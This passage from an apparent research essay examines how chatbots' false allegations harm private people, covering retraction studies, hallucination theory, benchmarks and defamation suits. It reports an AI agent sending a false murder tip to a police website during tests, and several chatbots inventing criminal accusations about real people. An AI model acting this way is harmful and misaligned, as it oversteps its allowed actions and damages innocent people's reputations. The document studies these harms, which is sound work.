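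One explanation is that a false claim lasts when it fits what people already believe. Many people expect the worst of politicians, especially those from the other party, but few expect a university student to slap his girlfriend. In another of Mickelberg and colleagues' 2024 studies, a false diagnosis of schizophrenia or major depression continued to harm people's judgements of a hospital patient after it was retracted. They suggest that the diagnosis fitted existing prejudices about mental illness.

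This would matter for the colleague whom a chatbot called a probable alcoholic because of her late mornings and jokes about wine. That label carries a stigma, so the allegation is more like the false diagnosis than the slap. A stranger's reputation may recover more easily if their group membership is unknown, although the student's name in Ecker and Rodricks's experiment was meant to trigger a stereotype and made no difference.

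Mickelberg and colleagues tried to make the allegations fit with other facts about John. Participants who read about the affair also learned that he and his wife had seen a marriage therapist, and those who read about the dog learned that he had taken it to the vet for a head injury. Harm remained after the retraction in the dog case but not clearly in the affair case, so adding a supporting detail does not reliably make the harm last after a retraction.

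False details may matter more when retracting them leaves something unexplained. People who stop believing that flammable materials caused a warehouse fire, for example, have no other explanation for it, and a correction works better if it also tells them that an arsonist started the fire. Nyhan and Reifler (2021) tested the same idea with a politician who resigned amid hints of a scandal, and found that giving another reason for the resignation worked better than a denial.

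A private person may have to give up more of his privacy to use this method. If a woman has left her husband and the neighbours do not know why, a false story that he hit her gives them an explanation. He can deny it, but that leaves them without one. To make his denial convincing, he would have to tell them the real reason, which may be her illness or his bankruptcy and is none of their business.

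The timing of the ratings may also explain the conflicting results. People who rate someone after each new piece of information tend to give the latest piece more weight, which favours the retraction, while people who give one rating at the end tend to give early information more weight, which favours the accusation. This could explain why the dog story left some harm in 2025 but not in 2024, when the same researchers used it with repeated ratings. It does not explain the results for the affair and the tree. Cohen and colleagues also found their largest effect in ratings that participants gave right after the refutation.

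Attention may be a better explanation. Participants in Mickelberg and colleagues' experiments spent about eight minutes on a study about one man, and the retraction appeared in capital letters. Cohen and colleagues' participants had to keep track of 27 candidates with two posts each, which left less time to revise their opinion of any one candidate. A landlord going through a pile of applications is more like the second group.

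Cohen and colleagues' design was also better at detecting small effects. Each participant rated nine candidates with refuted accusations and nine without accusations, so a participant who was generous or harsh to everyone did not distort the comparison. The studies that found no effect do not prove that corrections completely restore a reputation.

### People who miss the correction

The experiments make corrections look more effective than they usually are, because everyone in the corrected group saw the correction. Outside the laboratory, many people hear an accusation and never learn that it was false. If a correction undoes 80% of the harm among those who see it, but only a quarter of the people who heard the accusation see it, it undoes 20% of the total. When a chatbot makes the allegation, the accused person often cannot find out who was told. The threshold calculation should therefore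 assume that a correction undoes far less than 80% of the harm for most private people.

The corrections in these experiments also left little room for doubt. A newspaper admitted its mistake, or the researchers announced that John had not kicked the dog. But someone falsely accused of hitting his wife can often offer only his own denial and a search that found nothing. People who are not convinced by a correction keep more of their original belief.

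Time may weaken corrections too. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, write that people update their beliefs extremely well at first but seldom keep the change over time. As the title suggests, the likely reason is forgetting. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, the remaining harm did not grow between the first half-hour and two days, the longest gap tested. Those experiments don't show whether it grows over the years that a person may go on living among the same neighbours.

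*Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) reports eight experiments conducted during the 2020 US election campaign. Fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate but had minuscule effects on their attitudes. These results are less reassuring for a private person than for a candidate. Voters in the last two months of a presidential campaign have already heard a great deal about the candidates, so one more claim may change little. An allegation in a chatbot's answer, however, may be the only thing a landlord knows about an applicant.

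The accusations in these experiments came from acquaintances, social media posts, a newspaper or an ethics committee. An accusation from a chatbot might be easier to undo, because "the chatbot made it up" explains how the story could exist without anyone having had grounds for it. But Cohen and colleagues' refutations also explained where the false stories came from, and some of the harm remained. Much would depend on whether people believe that a chatbot can invent a detailed crime from nothing. Those who think it must have found the story somewhere would still suspect that there was some truth in it.

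### Corrected praise

Correcting false praise has a different effect from correcting a false allegation. In *Beliefs Don't Always Persevere*, Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler gave 253 students a biography of a fictional state senator, Michael Davis. Some also read a news story crediting him with a law that gave students free tuition, and some of those then read a correction saying the newspaper had confused him with another senator called Davis. On a ten-point scale of warmth, he scored 6.6 with the biography alone and 7.1 with the false story. After the correction he scored 5.8, below his score with the biography alone.

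A second experiment, with 323 students, compared praise with blame. For some participants, the false story now said that Davis had blocked the law. The table shows the average ratings from participants who rated only him.

| False story | Before the story | After the story | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| He sponsored the law | 6.6 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| He blocked the law | 6.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

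Davis ended up worse off in both cases, although the newspaper had made the mistake. Cobb and colleagues suggest that people try to remove the false story's influence but misjudge its size. On this account, people underestimate how much blame has affected them and correct too little, but overestimate the effect of praise and correct too much. A third experiment, with 997 students, tested whether people were simply disappointed that Davis had not sponsored the law. Telling some of the students that he had not yet joined the legislature when the law passed did not soften their reaction.

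The lasting harm from blame was less robust than the penalty for praise. When participants also rated the senator who really had blocked the law, Davis's rating recovered from 3.9 to 6.4, close to his initial 6.6. The difference between the two versions of the experiment was not statistically significant, but it suggests that an accused person may benefit when people can see who actually did it. That is possible when a model confuses someone with a real offender, as Copilot did with the court reporter Martin Bernklau, but not when the model invents the crime.

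The finding about praise may not apply to private people. Cobb and colleagues explain it partly by arguing that good news about a politician goes against the stereotype, and there is no such stereotype of nurses or bus drivers. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat a model's flattering inventions as harmless. If a chatbot says a teacher won a national award and her colleagues later find that she did not, her reputation may suffer, and they may also suspect that she made it up herself.

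### Questions and denials in headlines

A reputation can suffer even when nobody states the accusation as fact. In *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed readers newspaper headlines that made an accusation, posed it as a question, denied it, or were neutral, then asked for their impressions of the people named. Questions, such as whether a woman was connected with a fraudulent charity, did nearly as much harm as direct accusations. Denials, such as that a man was not linked with the Mafia, did less harm but still left readers with a worse impression than neutral headlines did.

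Readers have a sensible reason to react this way. *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (Swann, Giuliano and Wegner, 1982) proposes that people who hear a leading question assume the questioner had some evidence for asking it. This assumption is often right in ordinary conversation. Someone who asks whether a colleague has stopped drinking usually has some reason to think she used to drink. A headline denying that someone is connected with the Mafia invites the same assumption, because newspapers don't print such denials about most people.

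Innuendo may also be harder to correct. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* reports on experiments in which the psychologists Patrick Rich and Maria Zaragoza found that implied misinformation in news stories was harder to eradicate than misinformation stated directly. A possible reason is that readers who infer a claim have built their own explanation. The accused person also has no explicit statement to refute.

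People may also remember the subject of a denial but forget that it was a denial. *Hit or Myth* (Weigel, 2007) describes research by the psychologist Ruth Mayo, who found that for many people the "negation tag" drops off with time. Her example is a man who says that he did not harass a woman. Listeners connect him with harassment, and may still do so after they forget that he denied it.

In a similar experiment, Maciuszek and Polczyk (2017, *There was not, they did not*) played participants a one-minute description of a house. It described six objects as present and six as absent, and did not mention another six. The researchers asked participants, either immediately or a week later, which of the 18 objects the house contained. Those asked immediately made about as many mistakes about the denied objects as about the unmentioned ones. Those asked a week later wrongly remembered an average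 of 3.0 of the six denied objects as present, compared with 1.8 of the six unmentioned ones.

The gap was widest for objects that people would not expect in a house, such as a crane or barbed wire. After a week, participants wrongly remembered 2.9 of the six unusual objects they had been told were absent, but only 1.2 of those the description had left out. In a later experiment, participants made the same kind of error about things that a driver had not done. Maciuszek and Polczyk caution that the mistake may come from merely mentioning an object rather than from denying it, though the distinction matters little for a person named in a denial.

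### When a chatbot volunteers a denial

A user asks a chatbot who a local swimming teacher is. The chatbot describes his job and adds, "There is no evidence that he abused anyone." The user had not been thinking about abuse and will probably wonder why the chatbot mentioned it, even though the sentence may be true and a developer might regard it as a safeguard. A week later, the user may remember only that the answer had something to do with abuse.

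The denial also helps him very little, because an empty search is only weak evidence that a private person did nothing wrong. The user would lose almost nothing without the sentence.

However, experiments on common misconceptions have found that people who read a correction of a claim they had never heard do not believe it more than people who read nothing. So a denial may not persuade many readers that the teacher is an abuser. But those experiments measured belief in general claims, whereas Wegner and colleagues measured impressions of a person. A parent can choose another swimming teacher without believing anything definite about this one.

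When a user has already heard the allegation, as when a parent asks whether the teacher really abused a child, silence could look like confirmation. A chatbot that searched and found nothing should say so and explain how little that shows. If it can tell the parent that another chatbot invented the story, that is more useful still, because it explains why the story exists.

Holmen's case is harder. His complaint made the news, so a chatbot that searches for his name may well find reports that ChatGPT falsely accused him of murdering his sons. An answer based on those reports would be accurate and would clear him, but it would also link his name to the murder of two children for people who only wanted to know who he was.

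## Tests of what models say about little-known people

Existing tests give no reliable rate at which chatbots make false allegations about private people. But mathematical work on training and experiments with minor public figures both suggest that models invent most about the people who appear least in their training text. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, describes it as well established that, in general, models are more likely to fabricate information about things that are rarer in their training text.

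### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a lower limit on this kind of error. It concerns what they call arbitrary facts, such as the claim that a woman called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A huge number of such claims are plausible, few are true, and no rule separates the true ones from the rest. Their argument gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in the titles of published articles, which usually appear on several pages. What a man did at home one evening is much closer to an arbitrary fact.

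Their result concerns base models, which have had only the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. A base model will generate false statements about arbitrary facts at a rate close to or above the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training text. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended this result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If someone hides one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text does not give that birthday. So in more text of the same sort, about 20% of the birthdays would be new to the model. A base model learns to imitate the whole mix, including statements about people whose birthdays are not in its training text. About 20% of the birthdays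 it states will therefore be for such people, and nearly all of those will be wrong.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training text serves as an estimate of how many are missing from it. A model may well have memorised a birthday from a single obituary. The errors are mainly about people whose birthdays were not in the text at all.

Let s be the share of facts that appear once, w the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and N the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%:

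error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of its training text. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points, and with 100 million examples the third subtracts about 1.5. The error rate is therefore at least 18% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a suitable training method could keep the rate to about 20%, so this lower limit could not be much higher.

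The proof assumes that every wrong answer looked as likely as the right one beforehand, that one person's birthday is unrelated to another's, and that the training text is free of errors. It also assumes that users ask about the same mix of people as the text covers. Real text contains errors, and a landlord asks about people the text hardly covers, so real error rates could be higher.

Many allegations do not fit the birthday example. "Has this man ever been convicted of murder?" has only one wrong answer, so 2/w equals 2 and the formula sets no limit. A model can answer "no" about every stranger and almost always be right. A birthday question has hundreds of wrong answers, and "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" has countless ones, so under the theory open questions are a greater concern than yes-or-no questions. Kalai and colleagues count a biography as an error if it contains at least one falsehood,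 whether a wrong birthday or an invented murder.

Neither paper claims that invention is inevitable, despite the earlier one's title. A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a false birthday. The limit allows this because δ is large when a model imitates its training text badly, and that text is not full of people saying "I don't know". "Calibration" in this theorem does not mean the match between stated confidence and accuracy, and an abstaining model can still report its confidence honestly. In later stages of training, developers can teach a model to abstain, and the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose would reward them for it.

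### Names that seem familiar

A model that sometimes abstains needs a way to distinguish the people it has information about from those it doesn't. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The researchers traced activity inside the model and found that it declined by default, because a circuit leading to the answer "I don't have enough information" was active for any question. When the question named someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature representing known people and things suppressed that circuit, and the model answered. The name Michael Batkin did not have this effect, so the model declined to say which sport he played. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features, the model replied quite consistently that Batkin played chess.

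Even without outside interference, a model can make up a plausible answer about a person when it recognises the name but has no other information. Recognising the name suppresses the model's default refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper that other people wrote, but declined to name any paper by a less prominent researcher.

If other models work this way, they may be more likely to invent claims about people whose names are somewhat familiar than about complete strangers. A stranger's name may trigger the refusal, while the name of a man who has written hundreds of newspaper articles, none of them about himself, may be familiar enough for the model to answer. Martin Bernklau, the court reporter whom Copilot accused of the crimes he had covered, fits that description. This is only a possible explanation, because nobody has published a trace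 of Copilot's computation. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of what happens inside a model.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found that familiarity affects whether Google's Gemma-4-12B answers, as it did in Claude. Adding a "familiarity" signal at a single layer lowered the model's refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero. Pushing the signal the other way raised its refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%.

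Brzezinka tested twelve small open models from four families. In every family, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to tell real names from fabricated ones before the answer began. Most of the models answered anyway, and only Gemma-4-12B refused without being told to. A model can therefore contain the information that a name is unfamiliar even if its developer hasn't trained it to use that information to abstain.

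The study also measured how accuracy falls as subjects become less well known. Brzezinka sorted 1,200 Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities into ten equal groups by how often people read their Polish Wikipedia pages, and had each family's largest model describe a sample of them in one sentence. Bielik-11B, a model built for Polish, was right 68% of the time about the most-read group and 6% about the least-read. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B was right only 16% of the time even about the most-read group, and confidently made up the rest of its answers. Even the subjects in the least-read group had Wikipedia articles, which private people don't have.

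In the Gemma and Qwen models, the familiarity signal was nearly as strong for a writer whom almost nobody looks up as for a famous one, although Gemma's answers were less often right for little-read subjects. The signal rose more clearly with popularity in the models with extra Polish training. For two of these, Brzezinka could compare versions from before and after that training, which had strengthened the link. A model may therefore be worse at detecting gaps in its knowledge about people whose language was less common in its training data. All the models tested are much smaller than the leading chatbots, which may do better.

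### How many people the leading models recognise

In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models, most of them at or near the frontier, about 4,685 people and things. They gave the model a name and a short description, such as a job and an employer, and told it to answer "unknown" if it did not recognise the person. Another model then judged whether the answer contained at least one correct, specific fact that nobody could have guessed from the description.

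| Group | Average share of models that recognised them |
|---|---|
| Working researchers | 40% |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 12% |
| People listed as authors of OpenAI's report on GPT-5 | 9% |
| Invented people | 2% or less |

Mathematics gold medals are on public record, yet only about one model in eight recognised the average winner. Li and Shi conclude that models recognise people mainly through named things they have made, such as a software tool or a prize-winning paper. Bus drivers and dentists have rarely made such things, so they would probably score close to the invented people.

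The scores do not measure how often the models invented something, because "unknown" and a fluent false biography both count as zero. A model that declined to answer about every gold medallist would get the same score as one that gave each of them a criminal record. The prompt was also more helpful than most users' questions, since it identified the person and let the model answer "unknown". Someone who types only a name and "who is this?" gives the model less information.

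### A defamation test in five languages

*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test aimed directly at accusations. Apertus is a family of open models from Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. The test has two scenarios in which a user looks for information about a real private person. In one, a two-stage prompt leads the model towards a lawsuit that never took place. In the other, the testers look for an answer that is correct enough to identify the person but wrong about his or her life, the kind of mistake ChatGPT made about Holmen.

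The testers worked by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian, written in Cyrillic, because it has less training text. The models refused most requests for a biography. When they did answer, they added a disclaimer or produced text too inaccurate for a reader to reasonably connect it with a real person. The models rejected the imaginary lawsuit almost every time, except in Serbian.

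Serbian was also the exception in two of the team's other tests. The models warned users about harmful health advice in every language except Serbian, and they refused fewer requests about weapons in Serbian than in the other languages. The protection a private person gets may therefore depend on which language his neighbours use to ask about him. Developers do most of their safety training in a few widely used languages, and that training may not carry over fully to others.

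Xu and colleagues give no rates and do not state how many names they tried. They report that results varied widely between names and languages, so the choice of names could have changed the outcome. "Almost every time" could also be consistent with an error rate high enough to matter. If testers tried 60 names and found no false lawsuit, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The team judged the models good enough to release and better in this respect than other commonly used open models, but it published no figures for the comparison.

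Some of the refusals may also reflect general caution rather than a lack of knowledge, because the last stages of training made the Apertus models much more likely to refuse borderline requests of all kinds.

Anthropic tests a related ability, resistance to false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists this among the qualities measured. Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. But rejecting a false premise may be easier in a question about history or science, where the model was trained on the right answer, than in one about a private person's lawsuit, where it has no record either way.

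### General accuracy scores and private people

Developers have tested biographical accuracy for years, almost always on people with public records. FActScore, a test from 2023, split model-written biographies into individual claims and checked them against Wikipedia, which supported 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model gave false answers to 33% of the questions in PersonQA, its test about public figures. The models in both results have long been replaced.

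More recent figures mostly cover facts of every kind. Aigazine reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from late 2025, on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations and found that 0.8% of its claims were wrong. The share of responses with at least one major error was higher, at 5.8%, because a response contains many claims. Such an average can hide a high error rate on a rare type of question. If one conversation in a thousand concerned a private person, and the model invented something in every one of those conversations, the share of responses with an error would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points.

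AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, is more relevant because it separates wrong answers from abstentions. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, its hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. According to Keenable's *GPT-6 Astra is elite at agents, math and cyber*, this rate was 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. The test uses difficult questions with known answers, and they are not specifically about people. A model might abstain more readily when asked about a stranger.

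Newer models do not always abstain more. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer without searching. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Accepting more wrong answers in exchange for more right ones may be reasonable for trivia but bad for questions about private people.

### Whether confidence is reliable for obscure people

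A model could be well calibrated on average and still badly overconfident about private people. Suppose it makes 1,000 claims with 95% confidence, 980 about well-documented people and 20 about private people. If 941 of the first group and 9 of the second are true, then 95% of all the claims are true, matching the model's confidence, but only 45% of those about private people are.

There is little direct evidence on whether this happens. Li and Shi asked models how well they knew each person or thing, and found that the replies reflected how much text was likely to exist about the subject, rather than what the particular model could correctly recall. That may be harmless for an ordinary name without other details, but it would be misleading for someone who sounds important, such as the "chief physician" of a small clinic, because a model might claim to know about him because of his title.

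Signals from inside the model may be more accurate than its self-reports, but they also have limits. In Brzezinka's study, the familiarity signal helped predict errors even after controlling for the subject's popularity, but methods that examined the finished answer predicted errors better on average. This makes sense for accusations, because a familiar name suggests that the model has some true information about the person but doesn't show that a particular crime mentioned in the answer is real.

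### Web search and namesakes

A chatbot that searches the web is less likely to invent details, as Holmen's case showed. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a model trained to guess may still do so when the search finds nothing useful, which will often happen with private people.

Search also gives models a new way to confuse people who share a name, because a page about the wrong person looks like a source. In the earlier example, finding a record raised the probability of misconduct by a private person from 5% to 84%. That assumed a search almost never turns up a record for an innocent person. If there is also a 2% chance that the search turns up a namesake's misconduct, and the model cannot tell the two people apart, finding a record raises the probability to only 23%. For someone with a common name, the chance of finding a guilty namesake could be far higher than 2%.

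*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) shows how strongly a shared name can mislead a model. It tested whether models could tell if two historical sources about the Mongol world referred to the same person when the names were written in different scripts. Qwen3-8B, a small model, recognised all 54 pairs that referred to the same person. All 13 of its mistakes merged two different people. In ten of those cases, it kept the people apart when the researchers hid the names and left only the surrounding information. It sometimes merged two people even though its explanation mentioned conflicting dates, roles or family ties.

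A larger model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but modern private people are in some ways harder to tell apart. The Mongol sources gave a role or a lineage for each person, whereas a court notice and a staff page may share only a name, with nothing on either page to show that they concern different people.

Search agents, which run many searches in a row before answering, can also settle on the wrong person early. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of how such agents fail, describes one asked to identify someone from a few clues, including an economics degree and a news story about online abuse. Its first searches turned up a snippet from a crossword-solving website that mentioned a South Sudanese surname. The agent then searched for a South Sudanese economist, found a real one and gave his name as the answer. Before answering, it had noted that it still needed to verify the details.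 An agent asked to find out who committed a crime could make the same mistake, though the clues in this case were not incriminating.

### How a false statement grows

A user who reads something alarming about a person will often ask for more details. The new details can make the allegation seem better supported, even if the model produced them only because they fit what it had already written.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues showed how one false statement leads to others. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether any US senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale. When asked in a separate conversation whether Hale had attended that university, it correctly answered that he had gone to Bowdoin College. Across three sets of questions, GPT-4 identified 87%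 of its own false supporting claims when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT identified 67%.

The likely cause is that a model writes each word to follow from the text so far. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" before working anything out. After "Yes", a coherent continuation had to support that answer, so the model named a senator.

These rates are for models from 2023. When asked to think step by step before answering, those models answered every senator question correctly, and leading models now usually reason before they reply. But they still made some errors on the other two sets of questions when reasoning step by step, and most of those errors snowballed as before. Zhang and colleagues expected the same in longer, open-ended text, but they did not test that or follow-up questions from a user.

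Follow-up questions could plausibly have the same effect. Suppose a chatbot tells a landlord that an applicant has a conviction for assault, and the landlord asks "What happened?" The conviction is now part of the text that the model continues, so it may produce matching details, such as a victim, a bar where it happened and a suspended sentence.

The landlord can do a better check, based on Zhang and colleagues' method, by opening a new conversation and asking about the applicant without mentioning the assault. If the assault is missing from the new answer, he has good reason to distrust the story.

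### What the tests miss

Most factuality tests count a wrong birthday and a made-up rape conviction as one error each. A model could halve its error rate by getting more birthdays right while making just as many false accusations. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats defamation as a separate type of error, but supports this with well-known anecdotes. Its only figure is that "ethical violations", which also include wrong financial and legal information, make up 6% of hallucinations "in some analyses". That figure is a share of collected errors, so it doesn't measure how often a question about a private person produces an accusation.

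Detecting rare false accusations requires very large tests. If a model falsely accused one in every 10,000 private people it was asked about, a test with 1,000 names would have about a 90% chance of finding no false accusations.

The larger obstacle is establishing the correct answers. A researcher can check a model's answers about a senator against public records, but to check answers about a private person, she needs to know what he has and hasn't done. Publishing that information would expose the people the test is meant to protect. It could also end up in the training text of later models, which would then do well on those names but not on others.

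Testing models on invented people avoids this problem. Any specific claim about them is false, so researchers need no private information and can publish the results. *PhantomBench* found that models behave similarly towards non-existent concepts and rare real ones. This suggests that invented people are a fair substitute for little-known ones when measuring fabrication, although the study tested concepts, not people. Researchers have to check that no real person has the invented name, as Brzezinka did by searching for each one. Tests with invented names cannot show how a model treats someone it partly recognises, or whether it repeats rumours about real people or confuses them with namesakes.

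Volunteers could fill part of this gap. A few thousand people could ask several chatbots about themselves, with and without naming their home town, and report only how many answers contained a false accusation, so nobody else would have to see the answers. They would have to give their names to the companies whose chatbots they tested. People with something to hide would also be unlikely to sign up, so the results would be little help in estimating how often models make true accusations.

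## Reported cases and the burden of proof in court

People can find out that a model has produced an accusation against them without volunteering for a test. In late 2024, customers of Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, began cancelling contracts in unusual numbers. According to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), when sales staff asked why, the customers said they had learned from Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but the attorney general had never sued the company.

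Google's language model writes summaries, called AI Overviews, that appear above the search results. *Wolf River Google AI Lawsuit* (2025), Wolf River Electric's complaint, says the company discovered the false Overviews on about 2 September 2024. It quotes one that described a lawsuit against the company as still under way and mentioned high-pressure selling and contracts with hidden fees. The customers had read that the case was settled. Such differences suggest invention, although a real lawsuit would also go from filed to settled. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, Wolf River says that none of the web pages the Overviews linked to as sources reported a lawsuit against it.

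This allegation was very easy to disprove, because anyone could have called the attorney general's office and asked whether it had sued the installer. Futurism's *Pants on Fire* reports that some of the cancelled contracts were worth as much as $150,000, yet the customers apparently didn't call, since it was easier for them to choose another installer.

Wolf River sued Google in a Minnesota state court on 11 March 2025, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Four of its officers are also plaintiffs because some Overviews named them. Google denies defaming the company and says it fixed the problem quickly once it knew. Google moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back because Google had missed a deadline, according to *Large Libel Models*, Reason's collection of the law professor Eugene Volokh's posts on these suits.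 That ruling decided only which court should hear the case.

Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton in Canada, learned of an allegation against him in December 2025, when the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, confronted him with an AI Overview and then cancelled his concert, CKOM reports. He sued Google in Ontario in February 2026. In his statement of claim, he says the Overview falsely gave him convictions for sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm. Unpublished's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) adds that the Overview described him as having been put on a sex offender registry for 20 years, and that community members had complained to the organisers after reading it. Canadian press reports traced the details to another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname, which would mean the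 Overview conflated the two men.

MacIsaac's claims about what Google did are unproven, but the First Nation has publicly apologised to him, so there is little doubt about the cancellation or the reason for it. It is hard to blame the organisers. If they thought putting a child abuser on stage would be far worse than losing a concert, they had reason to cancel on quite weak evidence, like the landlord whose threshold was 9%. MacIsaac then cleared his name with them, helped by national news coverage that few people could get, but he still cannot tell who else read the Overview.

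AI agents can also take an allegation straight to the authorities. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In July, one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably led to no investigation. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

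A man named in a tip of this kind might have to answer questions about a murder from an officer who did not know that a machine had written the accusation. A two-month delay could also leave him unable to prove his alibi, because many doorbell cameras and shops keep recordings for only a few weeks.

### AI gossip

Wolf River learned of the allegation because it could ask its customers why they had left. Someone whose rental application is rejected or whose date stops replying usually gets no explanation.

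In *AI gossip* (2025), Krueger and Osler, philosophers at the University of Exeter, take up the view that chatbots' false statements are a form of bullshit and argue that chatbots can gossip too. As VICE's *AI Chatbots Are Sharing Rumors About Real People, and There's No Oversight* summarises their account, gossip needs a speaker, a listener and an absent third person, and it often passes a negative judgement on that person instead of reporting a neutral fact.

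The main example in the University of Exeter's *Feral AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame* is Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at the New York Times. After he published an article about emotional manipulation by chatbots, he found that several of them described his writing as sensational and questioned his ethics. No record can disprove such remarks. Libel law would not help him much either, because in most countries it protects opinions that do not imply a false fact. Gossip can therefore harm someone even if a court or fact-checker could not call any of it false.

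Krueger and Osler call gossip "feral" when it spreads between machines. A person who hears a rumour may find it implausible and say so, but they warn that one passing between AI systems could become harsher with nobody to object. The Roose case is weak support for this prediction, because the chatbots' similar opinions may have come from each other's output or from the same human critics of his article.

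Their worry about correction applies however the gossip spread. If Google removes a false statement about a man from Gemini, any similar statement in ChatGPT remains. He would have to question each chatbot in several wordings to find out which ones produce the accusation, then complain to each developer, and repeat this when a new version comes out. A bus driver, without Roose's large audience or his job writing about chatbots, would probably not start looking.

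Privacy can also limit the damage. If only one person reads a chatbot's answer and doesn't believe it, the answer harms no one's reputation, whereas the same words in a newspaper could reach a whole town.

### Why lawsuits give no rate of harm

Very few of these allegations reach court. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, June 2026) counted the eighth and ninth US libel suits over AI output, while hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots.

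Nine suits could come from a small number of harmed people or a very large one, because nobody knows what share of them find out or what share of those sue. If half find out and a tenth of those sue, nine suits would imply about 180 harmed people. If only 1% find out and 1% of those sue, nine suits would imply 90,000.

The people who sue are also unusual. They include a radio host, a political activist, a fiddler with a national following and a man whose life became a television series. People approach a public figure about what they have read, and he can often afford a lawyer or attract one. A company like Wolf River can use its contracts to show what it lost, but a private person who misses out on a flat has no comparable evidence.

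The allegations are also unusual because most involve a conviction, a lawsuit or a prison sentence, which official records can confirm or rule out. A man whom a chatbot falsely accuses of hitting his wife would find it much harder to prove his case, and suing would put the accusation in a public court record under his name. Such cases may be rare in court because models seldom make these allegations, or because the people accused stay silent.

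Complaints can also exaggerate. A plaintiff chooses which outputs to show, and may have obtained them himself by asking leading questions. Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* reports that a Utah man suing Google's parent company, Alphabet, attached to his complaint screenshots of AI Overviews that accused him of sex crimes. He says the accusations appear nowhere else. If so, the AI invented them. A judge would still want to know which searches produced them and who else had made those searches.

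The eighth and ninth suits are closer to traditional libel cases. The plaintiffs say that AI summaries overstated the accusations in published documents. Like the dentist with one angry patient, they cannot truthfully deny the whole story.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, an American radio host who comments on gun rights, brought what was apparently the first US libel suit over a chatbot's answer. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely answered that Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money.

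Riehl was unusually well placed to doubt this. He sat on the foundation's board, had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors, and knew that the model's training text predated the lawsuit. Within 90 minutes he established that ChatGPT had made up the accusation, and he never published it.

In May 2025 a Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment, ending the case before trial because the judge found nothing left for a jury to resolve. The court gave several reasons, each enough to defeat the claim. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025).

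The court also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a product known to make such errors. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the court rejected this argument because it would have made OpenAI liable for every false statement, however careful the company had been. Georgia law requires at least negligence. The court added that Walters was a public figure on the subject of gun rights, with an audience he could use to answer false statements. He therefore had to prove "actual malice", which in US law means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He could not show that anyone at OpenAI could have known this answer would probably be wrong. He had also suffered no loss, because the only person who read the story did not believe it.

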